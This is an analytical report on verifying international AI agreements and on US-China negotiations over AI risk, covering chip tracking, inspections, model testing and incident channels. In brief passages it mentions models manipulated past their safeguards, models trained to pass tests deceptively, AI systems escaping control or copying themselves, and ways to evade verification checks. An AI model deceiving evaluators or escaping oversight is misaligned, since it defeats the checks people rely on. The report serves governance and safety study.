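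The agreement gives Caster's argument some support. Magliveras's summary of its purposes includes safe and ethical AI but not human rights, and one of WAICO's stated functions is aligning standards. But Caster is predicting what WAICO will do, and it has not yet trained anyone or set a standard. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa have their own reasons for joining and could oppose Chinese proposals in the Council.

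Other observers think both sides make too much of the rules. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, describes WAICO as mostly a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. In *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) says WAICO appears to be a response to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership. He doubts that members would gain much independence, because a country that builds its economy on Chinese models may also come to depend on Chinese hardware and standards.

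Guey and colleagues also see WAICO more as a place where developing countries could agree on a common position to take to larger forums than as a rule-maker. This reading fits the agreement best, since WAICO has a broad mandate to co-ordinate policy but no evident means of enforcing it. It would also explain why China can call the UN the main channel while building its own organisation. If WAICO's members voted together in the UN Dialogue, they would have more influence there than they do separately, and China's influence would grow too.

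Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. Because Chinese models are cheap and freely available, many WAICO members are likely to use them and would benefit if the organisation pushed Chinese developers to test more thoroughly. Its mandate on risks and technical standards would allow this, but a developer could refuse without breaking any obligation that Magliveras describes.

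## Which ways of checking an AI agreement these positions allow, 2023 to 2026

China has asked for AI testing since 2023, and some developing countries want auditable rules, but none of them has said what a foreign inspector could examine. Researchers, most of them American or European, have tried to work this out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes JD Vance, the American vice president, on the problem they are trying to solve. When an interviewer asked him about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

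Shavit (2023) proposed an early design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, in which chips would keep records that inspectors could sample. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten methods by the permission they need. Five need little or no permission from the country under suspicion: satellite images, whistleblowers, power monitoring, customs data and financial records. Three are inspections, which need that country's consent. The last two need an agreement on how companies build advanced chips.

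The method of checking mostly determines who checks and what they see, but who makes the rule and what members get in return depend on the treaty. The evidence that a government holds a particular objection also varies in strength. The government may have stated the objection or acted on it, or outsiders may only infer it from the country's laws and interests.

### Declarations by a national regulator

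Most designs start with a declaration. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would have organisations with thousands of AI chips report which large clusters they own and what they use them for. A checker then has to establish four things:

- The company did the work it declared.
- That work complied with the rule.
- The declared clusters did no other large job.
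- Nobody has an undeclared cluster.

A cheat only has to get past one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

If a national regulator collects the declarations and passes on a summary, other countries see only the reported figures. A competent regulator could catch a company hiding a training run, but if the government helped hide it, other countries would not find out.

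This method is closest to what China has proposed, since its 2024 Shanghai Declaration left risk testing to national systems. China also already declares chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Developing countries have raised a different problem, which is that many regulators lack the staff to apply common standards. A treaty could address this by paying for training, which would also give members a benefit in return.

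### Satellites and electricity records

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed how well outsiders can find undeclared data centres. They conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

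Smaller sites are harder to detect because one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but none below. They caution that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

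Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government might also hide a larger site by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) looks at whether heat, sound or images would reveal chips on the seabed, and notes that nobody has shown such sites could train frontier models. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build underwater, so each contractor would be another possible source of a leak. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

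Electricity records can support the images, because a data centre, unlike most commercial buildings, draws a steady load day and night. However, outsiders can get the records only with the utility's co-operation or by spying.

Few governments have good satellites of their own. China could reasonably repeat its objection from the test-ban talks, and many developing countries would share it. Commercial satellites now show details smaller than a metre, so an international body could buy images and share them with all members.

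### Following the chips

Inspectors could also track chips from the factory to the data centre. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. A treaty body could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later check whether a random sample of chips is still where the owners say.

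Older chips are the main gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and nearly 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is many more than a large training run needs, although anyone breaking the agreement would still have to gather and power them.

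A chip register could apply equally to all members, but the companies at its centre are in the United States or countries politically close to it. China has repeatedly complained about the abuse of supply chains, so it would probably see a register run by those countries as another export control. China also makes its own AI chips, so a complete register would need inspectors in Chinese factories. Both obstacles are inferences, because no government has proposed such a register to China in a negotiation.

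*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes much further. It describes a US- and China-led agreement to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until they can do so safely. As Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it, the parties would move chips into monitored facilities and halt production at any factory they could not track. Monitoring would start at the computing power of 16 H100 chips, so it would reach universities and small companies in many countries that had not helped to write the rules.

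### The H20 summons

Chips could also report their own location. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules.

The Chinese regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took this as a reference to the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill. The regulator also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the H20's possible security risks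 and submit documents.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*). The regulator's statement, reproduced in heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, does not name the experts or describe a technical test.

The summons is the best available evidence on how China would treat a chip that a rival could locate or switch off. The government stated its objection and acted on it, even though Congress had only proposed the tracking rule. It may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chipmakers. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration eased its limits on H20 sales, which gave Chinese companies the chance to buy the chip again.

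The case is weaker evidence about devices that China had helped to design under a treaty that also covered American data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends developing checks for American export enforcement first and perhaps reusing them in international agreements. The case suggests a risk in that approach, because Chinese officials would know these tools mainly as a means of enforcing restrictions on China.

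### Devices on chips and network links

Baker and colleagues describe security features inside a chip that could sign a record of what the chip computed. These features offer the clearest view of a chip's work, but they are not yet secure enough. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies. China and the United States would also have little reason to trust each other's chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing insecure chips with 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion.

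Some designs go beyond recording and make a chip stop working unless it regularly receives permission. Koopmanschap and Barten found such "kill switches" in four of the eight proposals they compared, including the draft treaty on superintelligence. China's regulator objected to much the same function in the H20 case. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown might address this objection. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting a few of the host country's own chips grant the permissions, so that the other side's inspectors would know which chips were running but could not turn them off.

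Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a power sensor measures how much power they use. An inspector compares both with what the company declared. If the chips used much more power than the declared work needed, they probably did other work too.

The host would worry that a tap could steal secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose that both countries use the same simple, published design and watch the devices being made. The host could scan each one, take some apart and keep them all off the internet. The strongest taps would still require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips, and sensors cannot detect small violations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust, but does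 not cover how to check that the declared work was allowed.

No government has stated a position on jointly designed taps or sensors. The H20 case suggests that China would want to control any device in its data centres, and American companies would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese device in theirs.

### Visits to data centres

Visiting inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared list, read the chips' activity logs and look for signs of tampering. Seven of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

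Inspectors may not have to enter the server hall. Shavit suggests that the host could instead take selected chips to a neutral site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also considers live video tours in which the auditor directs the camera, and rates them as somewhat less invasive than a visit. But the auditor then has to trust that the video is genuine and comes from the right building.

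The evidence on inspection visits comes mostly from how states behaved under earlier arms-control agreements. China and India admitted inspectors to civilian sites but not to their nuclear weapons sites. By analogy, a government might admit inspectors to a civilian data centre but would not admit them to a military one, and it could move a forbidden training run to the military site.

Inspectors could also interview staff or run a programme for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider both methods fairly simple to set up, and a large project has many possible witnesses. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. Because of China's law on state secrets, a treaty would need to guarantee that staff there could speak to inspectors about violations. As AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer people may know about a violation.

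### Testing the models

Testing a model shows whether it is dangerous more directly than counting chips does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of test results as a separate problem from finding chips or ruling out large training runs. A company could pass a test with a weaker model, or one trained to give innocent answers, and then use a different model.

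Baker and colleagues describe how an inspector could test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The company supplies an encrypted model and the inspector supplies encrypted test questions. Secure hardware runs a program that both have examined and releases only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology with the American developer Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined. The method depends on a kind of hardware security that researchers have often broken. It also requires tests that measure danger well, and current tests do so only in part.

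China has stated its support for tests and for countries recognising each other's results, but not for foreign testers. Its data laws would probably restrict foreign testers, who could also learn what a model had been trained to censor. A workable compromise might be for Chinese staff to run tests that all members had agreed on, while inspectors confirmed only that the staff had used the right model. Developing countries would benefit if they received the results for models they import.

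### Revealing only whether a party complied

Several designs are meant to show inspectors only whether a company kept the rule. In Shavit's design, a chip occasionally saves a snapshot of part of the model it is training. The company also keeps a transcript of the training data, the settings and earlier versions of the model. If the transcript is genuine, repeating the training from it should produce almost the same snapshot. Inspectors have only parts of the training repeated, on secure machines, because repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original.

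At first the inspectors receive only a hash of each snapshot and transcript, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The company therefore cannot replace a file later without being noticed, and the inspectors cannot work out the file's contents from the hash. Purely mathematical proofs might remove the need to trust any machine, but Shavit found in 2023 that they were far too slow for frontier models.

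The two sides could do the repeat runs in a small data centre that they guard together, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspecting side supplies the chips and guards against tampering, while the host controls everything that leaves the building. The host might release only a pass or fail result for each test.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, outlines methods that would work even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, including some that use this kind of private computation. It describes the prospects for checking AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, as much poorer.

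These designs suit sovereignty better than most, because the host keeps its secrets and the same procedure can apply to every country. The same tools could also check promises of access. A country promised a leading model could verify that it was not getting a weaker one, as Baker and colleagues point out. But no government has accepted such a system, and nobody has built one that could withstand a determined state.

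The table lists the methods roughly from most to least acceptable to China and governments with similar concerns. The order is a judgement based on the evidence in the last column.

| Method | What outsiders learn | Likely obstacle | Evidence for the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| National declarations | Reported chips and training runs | Small regulators lack staff | Stated by the Group of 77 |
| Satellites | Location and rough size of large sites | Few states have good ones | Stated by China in the 1990s, then conceded |
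| Trusted clusters and proofs | Whether a declared run complied | Fear of hidden leaks | Inferred |
| Visits to civilian sites | Sampled chips and their logs | Trade and state secrets | Shown by conduct: Brazil's screens and China's closed weapons sites |
| Chip register | Who owns which chips, and where | Control by rival suppliers | Inferred from complaints about supply chains |
| Jointly designed taps and sensors | How hard the chips work, and samples of their data | Fear of spying | Inferred, partly from the H20 case |
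| Foreign testers | What a model can do | Data law and censorship | Inferred |
| Chips that a rival can locate or switch off | Location, with power to intervene | Foreign control | Stated by China and shown by conduct in the H20 case |

### One site of 100 megawatts

Suppose a civilian data centre in China draws 100 MW, and a treaty forbids unlicensed training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Assume that each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and can do 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure Shavit uses for an H100. Assume also that training runs at 40% of that speed.

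1. 100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW is about 71,000, or roughly 70,000 chips.
2. 70,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
3. 10^26 ÷ (2.8 × 10^19) is about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

The answer depends on the assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten assume only 1 kW per chip, which would mean 100,000 chips and 29 days. At 20% of capacity, the original 70,000 chips would need about 83 days. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so they would finish sooner.

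An outsider who knew the site's power supply and type of chip could therefore calculate the most computing it could do. Running at full speed for a year, 70,000 such chips could do about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. But the outsider could not tell whether the site had spent 41 days training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

The treaty's limit greatly affects how long this site would take to reach it. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the site would reach the lowest limit in about ten hours and the highest in nearly 14 months.

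Shavit's sampling method could fill the gap with few inspections. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 3,200 of the 70,000 chips at full speed, or 4.5%. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips will have saved at least one in any month. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 4.3% chance of holding evidence. The chance that none of *n* chips holds evidence is (1 − 0.043)^*n*, which falls below 10% once inspectors have checked 53 chips in the year, or five a month, rounded up.

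These figures apply to a run that reaches about twice the limit, because snapshots from before the limit can't show a violation. They also assume the company has declared all its chips and runs the recording software on every one. Shavit concedes that some chips would need exemptions, such as those used only for climate modelling, and that a cheat could abuse them.

The same inspections could be carried out by different people. The treaty could leave them to China's regulator, let American and Chinese inspectors visit each other's sites, or create an international inspectorate:

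| Question | National reporting | Reciprocal checks | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | All members could set a common standard | The United States and China | All members |
| Who checks? | The Chinese regulator | American inspectors, with Chinese inspectors at an American site | Staff of a treaty body |
| What do they see? | The regulator sees everything, outsiders only its report | Five chips a month and their logs | The same, but members learn only the result |
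| Does it bind everyone alike? | On paper, though regulators may differ in skill and honesty | Only the two countries | Yes, if every large site is covered |
| What do members get? | Little beyond information | A view of the rival's site | Results for all sites, and a vote |

National reporting is the easiest to accept and could begin first, but if the United States suspected the Chinese government itself, the reports would not reassure it. Images taken from outside could confirm only that the site was about as large as reported.

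Reciprocal checks give both governments a direct reason to co-operate, as they did for Brazil and Argentina. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The American and Chinese governments might both prefer such a deal to an agency they did not control. Other countries would have no say in the checks and would not see the results, although a dangerous model could harm them too.

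An international inspectorate best fits the stated positions of China and most developing countries. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang offered in 2025 to discuss "robust rules" under the UN, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from MIRI, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. He did not offer inspections. The United States may be the larger obstacle, given its vote against the UN's scientific panel on AI.

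The inspectorate would not have to be very large. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could detect training runs of around 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, at a time when the IAEA had 280 inspectors. He assumed there were 10 million chips, but Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million, so the same method would need roughly twice as many inspectors. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents.

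A sensible arrangement for this site would be for the regulator to report on all 70,000 chips and for international inspectors to choose a few and examine them at a neutral location in China. The regulator could not predict which chips they would choose, and no foreign official would need to enter the server hall.

### Are the acceptable checks too weak?

Governments largely know how to beat declarations and satellites used alone, since neither can show what a large data centre is doing. A sceptic could say that governments will accept only checks like these. Checks on sampled chips are stronger, but they could still be acceptable because they reveal little more than whether the company complied. A cheat would also have to evade several checks at once. Even if it hid chips from the register, it would still need to power and cool them, and to keep everyone who worked on them quiet.

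The objection is harder to answer for small or hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get worse as developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips. More intrusive inspections of declared sites would not solve this problem, because inspectors would still need to know where else to look. Koopmanschap and Barten left politics out of their analysis, but they acknowledge that "sovereignty frictions may bind earlier than technical limits".

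Counting chips also does not detect improvements in data and algorithms, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a treaty that restricts research as well. Inspectors would then have to examine ideas and small experiments. Governments that object to interference would probably resist this much more than chip counting.

The checks these positions allow may therefore be strong enough to enforce a rule on very large training runs, once engineers have built and tested secure recording devices, but they are too weak to enforce a rule on everything a state might do with AI. Baker and colleagues think checks can cover only the most advanced models, and only for a time, while countries prepare defences for when others catch up. A limited agreement that China and the United States both accept would serve that purpose better than a strict one that neither signs.

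### Who has written the proposals

Shavit wrote his paper at Harvard. Wasil and colleagues worked mainly at Georgetown and Cambridge, and three of the five people who wrote the Baker report work at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government. None of these researchers lists an affiliation in China or a developing country. Chinese officials could easily object that Americans designed the inspections they are asking China to accept.

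Chinese scholars have supported the general idea of verification, as Quan Yan did in a commentary on China's 2023 initiative. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice, among them Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, called for independent research on how states could verify safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states. Neither Quan nor the Venice group explained who would enter a Chinese data centre or what they could copy there.

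The clearest support from the Global South comes from politicians such as Eswatini's prime minister rather than from technical papers. These governments may care more about checks on the AI products they import than about counting chips in countries that build frontier models. An agreement could fund laboratories in Africa, Asia and Latin America to help design and attack the devices before anyone installs them. This would give governments in those regions a real part in the checks and might reveal flaws the original designers missed.

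### Writing sovereignty into AI models

So far, sovereignty has mostly been a reason to limit inspections. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest designing American AI to respect it. They worry that a rival might attack the United States if it expected American AI to become powerful enough to threaten the rival's survival. To reassure rivals, the United States could write respect for sovereignty into its model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how a model should act. A model might then refuse to help plan an attack that would destroy another state's independence.

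Patell and Guest see the specification mainly as a signal of American intentions. The United States could strengthen that signal by making changes to the text public, limiting access to models without the rule and auditing any decision to remove it. They do not think the specification could yet work as a guarantee. Developers cannot reliably make models follow their specifications, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train the model to ignore its specification. A later government might also have different intentions from the one that made the promise.

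A real guarantee would require China to confirm that known American models followed the rule and that the United States had no secret models. To do this, China might need access to tests of American models and to information about American data centres. The United States would then face the same questions about secrets and intrusion that it puts to China.

A specification of what AI models must refuse to do would fit the clause in China's 2023 initiative against using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs, but the Chinese and US governments would disagree about what counts as interference. A model that refused to help sabotage a power grid would satisfy the narrow legal rule of non-intervention. China has a broader idea of non-interference and could also want the model to refuse to help a foreign group criticise the Communist Party. American developers would probably reject that as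 censorship. A specification limited to coercion and attacks would be easier to agree on, and inspectors could test it with the same questions in every country.

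## Which catastrophic-risk rules China has accepted or refused, 2023 to 2026

China has accepted few rules on extreme AI risk, so inspectors would have little to enforce. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Since then, it has made one written statement with the United States on AI and nuclear weapons, and the two countries have agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. China's domestic guidance covers extreme risks in more detail, and some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government.

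### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*). But according to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted.

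The North America department of China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation to AI talks with the United States, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China's technical ministries attended in a supporting role, and compares the Chinese approach to past climate talks, which served partly to steady the wider relationship. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation and treated the talks as a matter of national security.

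In August 2024, a Chinese press release indicated that China and the US would hold a second round of their intergovernmental dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. But the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control or provide a way to check it.

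### What Chinese texts say about losing control

China's main official text on extreme risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a standards committee under the internet regulator first published in September 2024. The first version warned that future AI systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take control from humans, but its technical measures included little on these dangers, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #17*. The framework did call for research on explaining how AI systems work, and for tracking and sharing information about safety incidents.

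Version 2.0, published in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control as one of its basic principles. It calls for human control at key stages of a system's operation, so that people make the final decisions. It does not require developers to stop when a model reaches a particular capability, and it gives foreign governments no role.

Scientists have been more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, began in Britain in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio agreed on five things that no AI system should do:

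- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for specific, verifiable international red lines. Its statements do not bind the Chinese state, but they show that prominent Chinese scientists can publicly support limits much stricter than official policy, and negotiators can use their wording as a starting point. Xi has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control, but he has not said what AI behavior would breach that principle.

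### From Beijing to Shenzhen, 2026

Talks resumed after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) opens with the two leaders' agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the two governments meant different things by stability, and that the White House promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

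In July, a source told Quartz (2026) that China wanted technical engagement on AI this time rather than political talks, but trade officials led the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had set it up under the two countries' trade consultations and held a first session during talks from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement makes it easy for China to raise chip restrictions alongside safety.

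Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The two governments published almost the same agreement in different words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

| Subject | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
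| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", although researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*), and kept using the term "AI". The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but under a binding treaty a government could argue that it had no duty to report an incident because an ordinary AI model had caused it.

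The governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Guo called them an "important pathway" for global AI and wanted the UN to be central to governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

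Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to co-ordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions.

The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed on that subject. He gave two versions of the agreement, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

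According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reported that Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia jointly declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but that sentence is not about AI. Bessent's account is therefore evidence of what the American side believes it heard, and China could later describe the exchange differently without contradicting anything it has published.

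The incident channel was also still unfinished on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, when Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the governments were expected to settle its details in the following days.

### Six possible rules

These talks and texts suggest six rules that governments could try to agree on. The table shows China's position on each rule and how well the rule fits developing countries' requests for non-interference, equal participation and access. The judgements of fit are inferences, since no negotiation has tested most of them.

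| Rule | China's position | Non-interference | Equal part | Access | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Affirmed in writing in 2024 | Fits | Gives other states no role | No effect | None for the promise, but very intrusive ones to prove it |
| Incident warning | Agreed to a channel in 2026 | Fits | Poor while only two states take part | Little effect | None at first |
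| Exchange of pre-release testing methods | Supports testing; no exchange agreed | Fits | Depends on who can join | Helps small regulators | None |
| Action against terrorist misuse | Supports it in principle | Fits if the definition is narrow | Good if all states negotiate it | May restrict open models | Tests of models |
| Duty to stop an escaped system | Supports human control, but has accepted no such duty | Fits if the host state acts | Same duty, unequal ability | Requires technical help | Records after an incident |
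| Cap on training | Has not supported one | Hard to reconcile | Depends on the terms | Conflicts unless members share models and compute | Chip counts and samples of training records |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

China could accept the rule that humans must control nuclear decisions without changing much. Its leaders already have good reason to keep those decisions away from both machines and junior officers, and nobody can verify whether they do. The United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in 2022.

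The promise is weaker than it sounds because a human can be formally in control without exercising judgment. An officer with three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation may simply approve it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions. He thought commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments defined which decisions people must make.

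A better rule could require a person to confirm an attack warning with separate evidence before recommending a launch. Outsiders could check compliance only by examining nuclear command systems, which no nuclear power is likely to allow. Developing countries would lose nothing under the rule and would benefit if it prevented a war, but it would not address their older complaint that a few states keep nuclear weapons.

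### Warning each other of incidents

China and the United States have agreed to set up a channel but have not agreed on what to send through it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would have to report. The channel's usefulness depends on those details.

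*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel used only for communication. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups, while other channels would handle hostile acts attributed to a state. The two sides would also use it for routine exchanges so that it worked in an emergency. This design suits China's views on sovereignty, but a government would sometimes need to send a warning before it knew who was responsible. A researcher at CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, argues for speed, warning that a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

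Politics could also interrupt the channel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular, narrow meetings that draw on the two countries' agreement on military safety at sea. That agreement has lasted since 1998, but China cancelled a round of talks under it in August 2022 to protest against the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan.

A nuclear treaty offers a stronger model. Within months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires members to notify other countries of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border, and China joined it. A similar duty for AI would cover countries that the bilateral channel leaves out. Veja reports that OpenAI bots had broken into an Australian government portal, and the channel between Washington and Beijing gives Australia no right to a warning.

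### Sharing ways to test models

China has called for AI testing since 2023. In November 2026, according to Mint, Bessent said one aim of the dialogue was to share best practices for testing advanced models. The Chinese accounts of the 2026 summits do not mention testing methods, so China has not publicly committed to sharing them.

The two countries now have more to compare than they did in Geneva. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that a co-founder of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. Singer suggests discussing how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the problem. He thinks neither side should share specialist knowledge, in fields such as biology, that could make a model more dangerous, or prompts that extract sensitive data.

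This exchange would need no inspectors because neither government would have to open a model or a data centre to the other. For the same reason, neither would know whether the other had run the tests. Developing countries could use the methods on the models they import, but they would probably object if the United States and China chose the tests privately.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

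The Chinese and American positions are closest on the misuse of AI by non-state groups. China's 2023 initiative asks countries to act together against terrorist misuse, and Tsinghua CISS considers misuse by non-state groups the clearest opportunity for early co-operation, beginning with cyberattacks and biology. Bessent said the dialogue could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups, according to Yeni Şafak.

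Governments already have a legal precedent in Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004 with China's support. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Because each state enforces the rule at home, no foreign police are needed. Some developing countries complained at the time that fifteen Council members were making law for everyone. A treaty open to all states would address that complaint better than another Council resolution.

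The definition of a terrorist would cause more trouble. China's 2011 code of conduct listed terrorism alongside separatism and threats to a country's stability. If a treaty adopted such a broad definition, a government could demand that foreign developers block its critics. Negotiators could avoid this by banning specific kinds of help, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, regardless of who asks.

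Any capable government could check openly published models by downloading them, without entering the developer's country. But by then a dangerous model could not be recalled, so a serious rule would require tests before release, which would somewhat disadvantage countries that rely on open models.

### Stopping a system that escapes control

Version 2.0 of the safety framework and Xi's statements on human control both support stopping an AI system that escapes its developers' control. No Chinese text makes this a commitment to other countries. A treaty could oblige governments to require that developers have a working way to shut their systems down, to act when a system escapes, and to tell other governments what happened.

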